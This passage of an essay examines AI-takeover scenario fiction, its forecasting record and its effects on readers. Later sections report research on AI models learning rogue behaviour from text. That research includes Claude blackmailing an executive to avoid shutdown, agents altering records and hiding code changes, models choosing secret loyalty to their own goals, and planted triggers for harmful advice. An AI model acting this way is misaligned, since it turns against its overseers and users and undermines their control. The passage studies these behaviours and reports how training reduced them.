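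Harms has done well so far. By the team's own grading, the leading company was ahead by two months at most and China hadn't woken up to AI. The story also predicted that more Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. The team now calls public attention its biggest error, because the results of the survey it chose have hardly changed. It suspects the survey was a bad choice, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago. That may be right, but it is still fairly clear that the team predicted revenue and the automation of programming better than it predicted what governments and voters would do.

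### Does the writer start from the ending?

Mike Pearl, who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios, made a more basic objection in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. He wrote that speculative writers start from an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, including only the steps that lead there, because "fiction is a cheat." He added that readers will still take the story for a prediction even if the writer is completely open about this.

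The *AI 2027* team says it did the opposite, writing forwards one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending. Nobody outside the team can verify that, but the two rounds of drafting, the war games and the hundred commenters make it believable. Pearl's description fits the hopeful ending better than the grim one. The team wrote the slowdown branch to show how things might go well, so it knew roughly where that branch had to end.

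Writing forwards doesn't remove bias, though. The writers already took AI takeover seriously when they began, and this shaped what seemed plausible to them at every step. Huang noticed that the forces driving the story were exactly the ones AI safety researchers already worried about. Labor economists using the same method might have made strikes the main events of 2027.

That is why Kokotajlo wanted other people to write their own scenarios. In 2021, in *What 2026 looks like*, he had already challenged anyone who later mocked his errors to produce an equally detailed scenario written that same year. If it was more accurate, he wrote, "I bow deeply in respect!" This protects a forecaster from people who made only vague predictions at the time and later claim to have known better. But it is a little unfair to critics who think that nobody can know such details, because their honest forecast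 would be short.

One sceptic accepted part of the challenge in the post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which is a list rather than a story, so it is easier to grade but much less fun to read. The post says that gloating at Christmas 2027 won't count without a prediction on record. It forecasts that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027, and that nothing particularly scary will happen beyond the hype of 2025. The attack on Hugging Face already makes the second prediction look doubtful.

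The team's own contest offered thousands of dollars in prizes but drew only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality, according to Kokotajlo. In one, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world unites. Kokotajlo especially wanted entries from optimists at AI companies, who he thinks owe the public an account of how AIs will be made safe and who will control them. He considers the slowdown ending the most detailed hopeful scenario anyone has written, and he finds that ironic.

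A scenario can take less than half a year to write. The team has run sessions in which people write for three hours and then spend an hour reading one another's work. At one session they taped the results to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest. Kokotajlo also suggests following *AI 2027* until one stops believing it and writing a new continuation from there, as fan fiction writers do.

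Beginners might borrow his dates and fix the problem that Huang identified. If a nurse writes, "By 2029 AI has transformed hospitals," nobody could grade her forecast. She could instead write that by June 2029 at least one British hospital lets software discharge patients without a doctor's signature, and note in the margin that she would bet on this at even odds. In the next paragraph, the hospital's chief executive resigns after a parking scandal. She puts no odds beside that, so readers can see that it is only there for the story.

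### Who read them, and what followed

The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and that 166,000 watched one long interview about it. Team members spoke at Harvard and at OpenAI. These are the team's own figures, and a visit may last only a few seconds, but probably few of the stories discussed so far reached so many people so quickly without a film studio. Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, though the subcommittee might have invited a former OpenAI employee with strong views even without the scenario.

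The scenario's most famous reader is Vice President Vance, who wins the 2028 election in the story. Gizmodo reports that he has said he read it. His statement is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but not that he believed the story or that any policy changed because of it.

Two later scenarios may have had more direct effects. In February 2026 Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story in which AI puts large numbers of office workers out of work. Share prices fell afterwards, and Pearl writes that the story caused the dip. That is plausible, since traders can react within minutes, and even those who don't believe the story may sell if they expect others to. But share prices fall for many reasons, and Pearl gives no figures. A better test would compare the share prices of companies that the story describes as victims with those of similar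 companies that it leaves out. If the first group fell much further on the same day, with no other news about them, the story would be the likely cause.

"Europe 2031" appeared in June 2026. Its eight writers describe themselves as AI researchers, think-tankers and investors with experience of European policy. Unlike *AI 2027*, it has a heroine, Caroline, who first appears in a Washington bathroom, her hands shaking. She fails to persuade Europe to build up its own AI in time, quits her job, and ends up depending on a rich friend for money. Hackers with AI tools overwhelm Europe's defences, and the United States and China hold all the power. Near the end, the writers say that Europe could still have changed course in 2026. A story with that message probably did start from its ending, so Pearl's objection is much stronger here than it is against *AI 2027*.

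Pearl relays a report in the Guardian that members of the European Parliament had read the story, that unofficial talks between British and German diplomats had drawn on it, and that it had fed "a feverish discussion of the urgency for EU tech sovereignty". The readership in Parliament is the best established of these effects, because members can be asked whether they read it. The effect on the discussion is harder to judge, because the story came out around the time of a G7 summit and European politicians who already wanted more independence from American technology had good reason to cite it. Kokotajlo's defence of his own scenario, that people who have made up their minds will cite whatever is available, applies here too.

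Pearl finds this influence frightening, although he grants that such stories can clear away "mental fog" about a situation that people discuss without thinking it through. He told readers of his own book not to base decisions on it, and explained that working through disasters was just a habit that helped him with anxiety. They told him he had scared them, then asked him for advice.

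## Testing what a story does to its audience

Pearl knows he scared some readers because they told him. But readers who get bored and stop early seldom contact the author, so letters and reviews are a poor guide to how a story affects ordinary readers. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure the effects of other kinds of fiction, and a few researchers have measured how people respond to warnings about AI.

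### Why a story might persuade

The main theory concerns narrative transportation, which is how absorbed a reader or viewer is in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig introduced the term, comparing a reader to someone who travels to another world. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock turned the comparison into a theory of persuasion. According to *Empowering Stories*, a later study in the same tradition, they also wrote a questionnaire for people to fill in after a story, covering their attention, emotions and mental images.

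On this theory, *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, explains that absorbed readers are both less able and less motivated to think of objections. Someone who hears in a lecture that an AI could take over a country's grain ports may immediately ask why the lawyer didn't check who his client was, but may never think of that question while reading the chapter and worrying about the minister.

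If the theory is right, absorption helps a foolish story as much as a careful one. It is also hard to prove that absorption causes the persuasion. *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* recounts Green and Brock's finding that highly absorbed readers were more likely to adopt a story's values. But people who already hold those values may become absorbed more easily.

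Stories don't always persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that fiction about conspiracies did not persuade people. In research on correcting misinformation, many of the studies in which stories worked compared them with no correction at all, so they can't show that a story works better than a plain correction. Some of the studies in which stories failed used messages too short for anyone to become absorbed in.

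Strong feelings don't guarantee action either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters about climate change that an AI had written as if from the future. The experiment showed clear limits to what the letters could achieve, even when they increased emotional engagement.

### Killer robots and dystopias

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion about autonomous weapons, and described the results on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling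 the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition to them.

Across the whole sample, neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first, but this was true only of the keenest fans.

Nobody watched a film during the survey, so it measured the effect of remembering old films rather than seeing a new one. The fans may also have distrusted military machines before they saw any of these films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, although testing enough subgroups will eventually turn up an effect in one by chance. On the dispute over *The Terminator*, the survey suggests that a passing mention of killer robots has rather little effect on most people in either direction.

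Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments on dystopian fiction in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence for the common belief that such stories make people trust politics less and feel less able to influence it.

The result may not carry over to AI. In a typical dystopia the hero fights a cruel government, whereas the humans in many takeover stories have nobody to overthrow until it is too late. But in *Terminator 2* the heroes blow up a computer company's laboratory, and the audience is meant to cheer. An author whose heroine does something similar should find out whether readers come away thinking real people ought to do it.

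### Making a distant risk personal

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on imagined disasters other than AI takeover. They use an AI program that helps people write about their own lives in a hypothetical future. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The program uses the answers to write an opening, work out how the disaster might affect that person, and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, and the program suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

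The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. A second group read an expert's story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. The third used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, followed the same plan, but the first group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites and the second read an expert's story from a NATO workshop.

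The results below are in standard deviations. A difference of 0.36 would put the average person in one group above about 64% of the other group, and a difference of 0.80 above about 79%. The last column is the second column of figures minus the first, so it is only approximate.

| Outcome, measured straight after the task | Own story compared with expert's story | Own story compared with irrelevant writing | Expert's story compared with irrelevant writing |
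|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels close to one's own life | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) | −0.06 |
| Satellite security feels close to one's own life | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The last column matters most to novelists, who have to write one story for everybody. The experts' stories made both risks feel much closer, but they hardly changed what people wanted done about them.

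Even the personal stories changed opinions about satellites much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, but they didn't test this directly. It is hard to say which topic AI takeover would resemble, since most people have seen a film about it but few have an opinion on how to prevent it.

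The participants' complaints are as useful as the averages. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise, because it helped people picture the problem, and criticism, because they didn't believe it. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." The program once mentioned a phone call to an aunt who had died.

About 13% of the critical comments in the science experiment came from people who had become so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. The same could happen with a takeover story. A reader might vividly imagine finding no bread in the shops without understanding why the software was trying to control the ports.

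Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately, so we don't know whether the effects lasted. The expert texts were also stories, so the results don't show whether a story works better than an argument.

### Warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read either a story of AI takeover or a plain argument for the same claims. The nearest is Field's (2025) survey of AI specialists, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of the 111 respondents, 87 got past the section where each read one of four texts, chosen at random. One text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field picked as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Two were more conventional warnings, by Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction.

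Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read, and the slight drift toward concern was too small to distinguish from chance. One respondent, asked what was wrong with the assigned reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But with only about 22 readers per text, a simple comparison between groups has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Field could therefore have missed a scenario's effect on these experts even if it was as large as the satellite story's effect on the public.

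The survey also found that 63% of these specialists had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Respondents who knew the idea tended to be more worried, though that may be because worried people read more about it. Either way, a story that explained the idea well could teach it to many people who build AI.

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked members of the American public how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the first small poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. The researchers eventually suspected that the counterarguments they had printed underneath were responsible. When they removed these and polled 500 more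 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. An author who asks friends whether her story was convincing may likewise hear yes even if the story makes no case for AI risk. AI Impacts calls its polls "small and scrappy", and it found that people also gave different answers depending on whether they used a slider, buttons or a text box.

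Given the effect of the counterarguments, authors who print objections beside their stories, as 80,000 Hours did with the Sable video, may persuade fewer people. I don't think that is a good reason to leave the objections out. One reader of the results suggested following each objection with a reply, which is a sensible compromise.

Longer warnings seem to change people's views more. Alexia Georgiadis, working with the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read a news article or watched a news video. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it for the first time. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

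However, everyone in these surveys saw a warning, so there is no comparison group. People who answer a question about extinction, watch a video about AI extinction and then see the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, so some of the rise may be politeness.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, included a "Doomsday" condition mainly to check that their method could detect any change. People in this condition read excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. The researchers analysed 97 of them, after excluding those who did badly on a reading test. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of human control, the subject closest to takeover, was inconclusive.

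Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, to avoid repeating themselves, so a change in the answers could come from the new questions. They asked the same question about society both times, so that result is more reliable, but this condition also had no comparison group.

In the main experiment, the other 718 people read neutral texts about AI that used either humanlike wording, such as "how they think", or mechanical wording. The choice of wording made little difference. A writer who uses a single phrase such as "the AI wanted the ports" is therefore unlikely to mislead many readers in one sitting, though reading such phrases over a lifetime might mislead them.

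The largest reported change happened at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

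The jump in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience chose the same range both times. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised both sets of estimates.

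Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Most interestingly, nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. These groups are tiny, but Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects on people who were less familiar with a subject. A newcomer probably gets more from a takeover story than someone who has argued about AI for years.

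### Jobs or extinction

Some campaigners who worry about extinction think it is the wrong thing to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

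The four researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, offer three explanations. Reminders of death make people defensive. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. People also engage more easily with things that relate to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They also address an obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with influencing opinion and policy on nuclear weapons even though nuclear war was also an abstract danger that could end civilisation. They answer that millions of people in 1983 still had real memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War, which the film could evoke.

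Their advice makes sense for a campaign that needs petition signatures next month. It is weaker for storytellers, because a one-sentence message can't explain how a takeover would happen, and an unexplained extinction is bound to sound remote. The researchers did include one message that used storytelling, about an AI that "was a good therapist" until it made someone doubt what was real. It did badly enough to lower the average for mental health, but one sentence is too short for anyone to become absorbed in a story.

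Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. It might, but a law that protects teenagers from chatbots wouldn't necessarily do anything about a system that resists shutdown. Participants in their focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and often thought that retraining was their own responsibility. The message test took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so campaigners and novelists now have at least one real event to point to.

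Some people object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. A *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits.

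Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion of the two shouldn't be "either-or". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* adds that Hoes had called the long-term risks "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was presumably against this result.

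The experiments were large and had a proper comparison, so they are the best evidence here on any question about AI warnings. But they tested headlines, which take a few seconds to read, and a two-hour film may affect people differently. They also measured what individuals worry about, while Bareis and colleagues' complaint was about regulation. A parliament can run out of time for a subject even if every voter still cares about it.

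### Reagan, Biden and the films they watched

A story can matter without changing the average reader if it reaches the right one. People often cite two anecdotes about American presidents as examples. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could really happen, and the general replied a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. About fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

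In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, the first of the two films about the Entity, before signing an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given him more to worry about. But Biden would probably have signed an order anyway, since he had also seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and his staff were already negotiating safety commitments with AI companies that summer.

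The Reagan story is stronger because it includes a step between the film and the policy, in which Reagan asked a question and someone who knew the answer looked into it. Even so, nobody can know what would have happened in 1983 without the film. Officials who were already worried about computer security might eventually have got their directive anyway.

Both anecdotes also come from a biased sample, because presidents watch many films and journalists don't write about the ones that had no effect. The two cases show that a film can bring a subject to a powerful person's attention, as *AI 2027* apparently did with Vance, but not how often this happens or whether the person learns anything true. *WarGames* did well here partly because a general can answer the question "could someone really break in?" The equivalent question for a takeover story might be "could we still switch off the software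 that runs the ports?"

### A test that a writer could run

The author with the story about the grain ports could run a better test than several of these for a modest sum. She needs three texts of about the same length, and a computer to decide at random who reads which:

- her story
- a plain argument that makes the same claims, with examples
- another story of hers that has nothing to do with AI

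Comparing the story with the plain argument shows whether telling it as a story helps. Comparing the story with the control shows whether the story has any effect. The plain argument has to be good, so the story's writer should ask someone who prefers essays to write it. If the story explains why the port authority depends on the software and the argument doesn't, the story will do better because it contains more information.

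She doesn't need to ask people's opinions before they read. Random assignment should make the groups similar, and if she asked about extinction beforehand, everyone would know what the test is about. After they read, she can ask about the following, in this order.

She asks readers of her story and readers of the plain argument to explain, in their own words, why the AI wanted the ports and why nobody switched it off. A reader who answers "It became conscious and hated us" has replaced her plot with that of *The Terminator*. She then gives everyone, including readers of the third text, a new case in which a hospital plans to replace the software that sets its staff rota. They have to say what could go wrong if the current software were very capable and its only goal were to fill shifts. Someone who has understood instrumental convergence may suggest that it would try to prevent its own replacement.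 Two people should mark these answers without knowing which text each person read.

Readers of the first two texts mark the first sentence they didn't believe. Forty marks beside the same sentence are more useful than an average plausibility score of 3.4 out of 5. She can also add a decoy question, inspired by the music argument, that asks whether the text gave good reasons to think AI will make shipping cheaper for consumers. If many readers say yes when the text never mentioned this, she shouldn't put much faith in their other ratings.

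To measure what the audience believes about the real world, the writer can reuse the question about 100 imagined worlds, asking only in how many the AI takes over. Everybody should answer in the same format, since the format affects the numbers. Because of what Jones and Paris found, she should also ask whether violence against AI companies would be justified. If her story makes more people say yes, she has a reason to rewrite it even if the other results are good.

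**What readers would do** is the hardest part to measure. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue for experiments on technologies that don't exist yet, but warn that people today may not behave as real users of those technologies would. If she asks readers whether they would switch the AI off, many will say yes whether or not they would do it. She could instead give each reader five minutes in charge of the port, with 41 ships waiting, a worrying review of the software, and a small cash bonus for every ship unloaded, and count how many switch it off.

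A follow-up four weeks later should repeat the questions without letting anyone reread the text. Some effects will have faded, but others may have grown. The psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that fiction's persuasive effects can increase over time. Harms remembered his false fact about Disney World long after forgetting the novel it came from, so she should also ask readers to retell the text in three sentences and say whether each event was real, invented or a prediction.

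Some people won't come back. If 80% of those who read the plain argument return but only 60% of those who read the story do, the story's missing readers may be the ones who hated it, which would make the story look better than it is. For the same reason, she should keep people who fail the comprehension questions, since any confusion the story causes is part of its effect. Hou and colleagues discarded such people after their reading test.

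About 300 people per group would give her a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, which is why Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for that number. At £3 per person per session, three groups would cost £2,700, not counting the follow-up. She should write down beforehand which result would count as failure. For example, if readers of the story become more worried than readers of the argument but do no better on the hospital question, the story has frightened people without explaining anything, as some critics accuse the genre of doing.

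A writer who can't afford to test a story on 900 strangers can still find its worst problems with twelve. Twelve readers are too few to show whether the story changes anyone's estimate of the risk, but each of them can retell the plot. If five say that the AI woke up one night and decided to destroy humanity, the writer can fix the story before paying anyone else to read it.

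## Considering what AI systems learn from the stories

A takeover story posted online may also end up in an AI system's training data. Companies that build language models copy enormous amounts of text from the web, including fiction, and train the model to predict it. This first stage is called pretraining. In the later stages, called post-training, the company demonstrates and rewards the behavior it wants, such as answering politely and refusing to help build bombs. The pretraining text contains decades of stories about rogue AIs, and some researchers worry that a model will act like a rogue AI when a situation resembles the beginning of such a story.

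Gwern used this idea in the plot of a 2022 story, in which an AI called HQU comes across a scrap of text about Clippy. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless real example. Researchers trained a model on sentences saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they prompted the model as Latent's AI, it replied in German. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the subject, told Transformer that the larger danger was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

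### The blackmail test

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of the email at an invented company, Summit Bridge. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* recounts, the emails revealed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to take the model offline, and implied that he was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long run. Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, depending on the version of the test. Other companies' models sometimes did the same.

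Any novelist would know what the affair was doing in that inbox. Anthropic's researchers came to suspect that the model had responded to the same cue, treating the emails as the opening of a drama and continuing it as an AI in a drama would. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's technical account, considered three explanations:

1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior.
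2. Training for other skills had produced it as a side effect.
3. Safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model used email on its own. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, adds that when they ran a scaled-down version of the post-training on a smaller model, the misbehavior fell slightly and then levelled off. If post-training had been teaching the model to blackmail people, the rate should have risen.

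Another clue came from a test in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". The name "Claude" apparently kept the model closer to the character Anthropic had trained it to play, though it still misbehaved quite often under that name.

The researchers then tried several remedies. The amounts of text below are in tokens, word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.

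| What the researchers added to training | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| 30 million tokens of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests | Misbehavior fell from 22% to 15% |
| The same kind of scenes, with the AI explaining its values as it declines | From 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | From 22% to about 1% |
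| Documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| 12,000 such stories, compared with the documents alone | Blackmail and similar misbehavior fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 |
| Descriptions of software tools, added to ordinary safety exercises | A small but significant improvement |

(The 22% is an average over three tests and the 65% covers blackmail alone, so the rows don't form a league table.)

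Training on thousands of examples of good conduct had surprisingly little effect until the examples included the reasons for it. Training on advice worked even though the user, not the AI, had the dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of bad conduct went back up to 19%.

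The stories were unlike most novelists' work. A language model wrote them, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users, while none targeted blackmail. The narration described the AI's inner life as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

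Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. But it had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble that test, and in unfamiliar situations Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes AI agents in new simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a code change. Anthropic says it can't rule out other failures.

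### Did fiction cause it?

Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post names science fiction as the most likely source of the model's expectations about AIs. Journalists were less tentative. The Indian Express wrote that Anthropic had "traced" the problem to such text, and Ars Technica titled its article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Thubron's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (2026) reports that Elon Musk replied to Anthropic, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too."

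None of Anthropic's published experiments shows that rogue-AI fiction caused the blackmail. To test that directly, the company would have to pretrain one model with such fiction and another without it, then compare how often they blackmail Kyle Johnson. It showed instead that training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduces blackmail, which could happen whatever caused the behavior. In the first story experiment, the comparison model was trained without any extra documents, so stories about kind humans might have helped too.

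In the test with the random names, the model behaved worse when it was further from its trained character, but the test doesn't identify the source of that behavior, which could be crime novels, news reports or essays about AI risk.

A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article offered a rival explanation, that AIs misbehave in both fiction and reality because it serves their goals. Some of the models' written reasoning fits this. In one version of the test, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reasons that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, and concludes that it has to act. But a model playing a rogue AI would write the same thing, so the transcripts don't show which explanation is right.

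In the clearest reported case of a Claude model picking up a bad role from its training data, the source was Anthropic's published research rather than fiction. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted in Transformer, the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from that research during training. Anthropic had put the transcripts online, and they had probably ended up in the training data. The company needed extra measures to remove the behavior.

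### Changing what a model reads

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that differed only in the material about AI in their pretraining data. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of the pretraining data by filtering out most text about AI, along with text that portrayed intelligent non-humans, including HAL, negatively. Other models got the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well.

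The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, which they based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often the models picked the bad answer before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
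|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Bad-AI documents added only at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would pick the bad answer half the time, so the ordinary model was closer to guessing than to scheming. Still, the large differences are good evidence that text about AI can shape how a model expects an AI to behave. They don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and safety research along with the novels, and the added documents mixed research papers and news articles with science fiction and film plots.

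Post-training narrowed the gaps between the models but didn't close them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good documents. Oddly, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away. Post-training didn't undo the harm when the bad documents appeared only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining.

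The bad documents added throughout training totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, the equivalent of some 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Many of the documents were tailored to the test questions, and they made no difference on questions they didn't cover. The smaller batch added at the end of training was equivalent to almost 4,000 novels and did much more damage. So the timing and concentration of the documents, which a writer can't control, seem to matter more than their volume.

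The experiments are also limited because training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. And picking the better of two answers is very different from deciding what to do with a real executive's email.

The same paper also tests fiction alone, but only friendly stories. One set consisted of out-of-copyright novels with kindly AIs added, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. Another had about 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special symbol. Both did much worse than the direct documents, and Tice and colleagues call the results negative. They suggest that too much of the stories' text is scenery and plot, and that such small models may be unable to apply a lesson from Huck's adventures to a decision about their own shutdown.

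Anthropic's stories did help. They narrated the AI's reasons in detail, but the models were also more capable and the tests were different, so nobody can say which of these differences explains the gap in results. Apparently no one has yet published the opposite experiment, adding or removing only stories about rogue AIs.

### Stories with no AI in them

*Story Imprinting* (2026) makes the question harder because its stories contain only humans. The researchers gave finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a little extra training on short invented stories. In one set of 6,000 stories about people giving advice, 100 feature a helpful adviser who starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults him. Afterward, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the sabotage stories, it almost never gave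 harmful advice.

In another set, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they hated the subject. The model trained on these became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. In a third experiment, helpful characters had the odd habit of talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. Afterwards the model tended to bring up bees. It picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant.

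The model was trained on these stories in concentrated form after pretraining, and they barely had plots, so the result may not carry over to novels scattered through a vast collection of web text. If it does, HAL, who is polite and capable, is a worse influence than Skynet. The treacherous butler in a country-house mystery, who would remain in the training data even if all the science fiction were removed, may be worse than either.

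### Whether to publish

Some people conclude that writers should stop telling these stories. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands that already exist, and that its effect on human readers matters more. The experiments mostly support the first claim. If tens of thousands of novels' worth of targeted text moved a small model by six percentage points, and only on the questions the text covered, one novel among everything else on the web probably has no measurable effect. It is less certain that the story does human readers any good.

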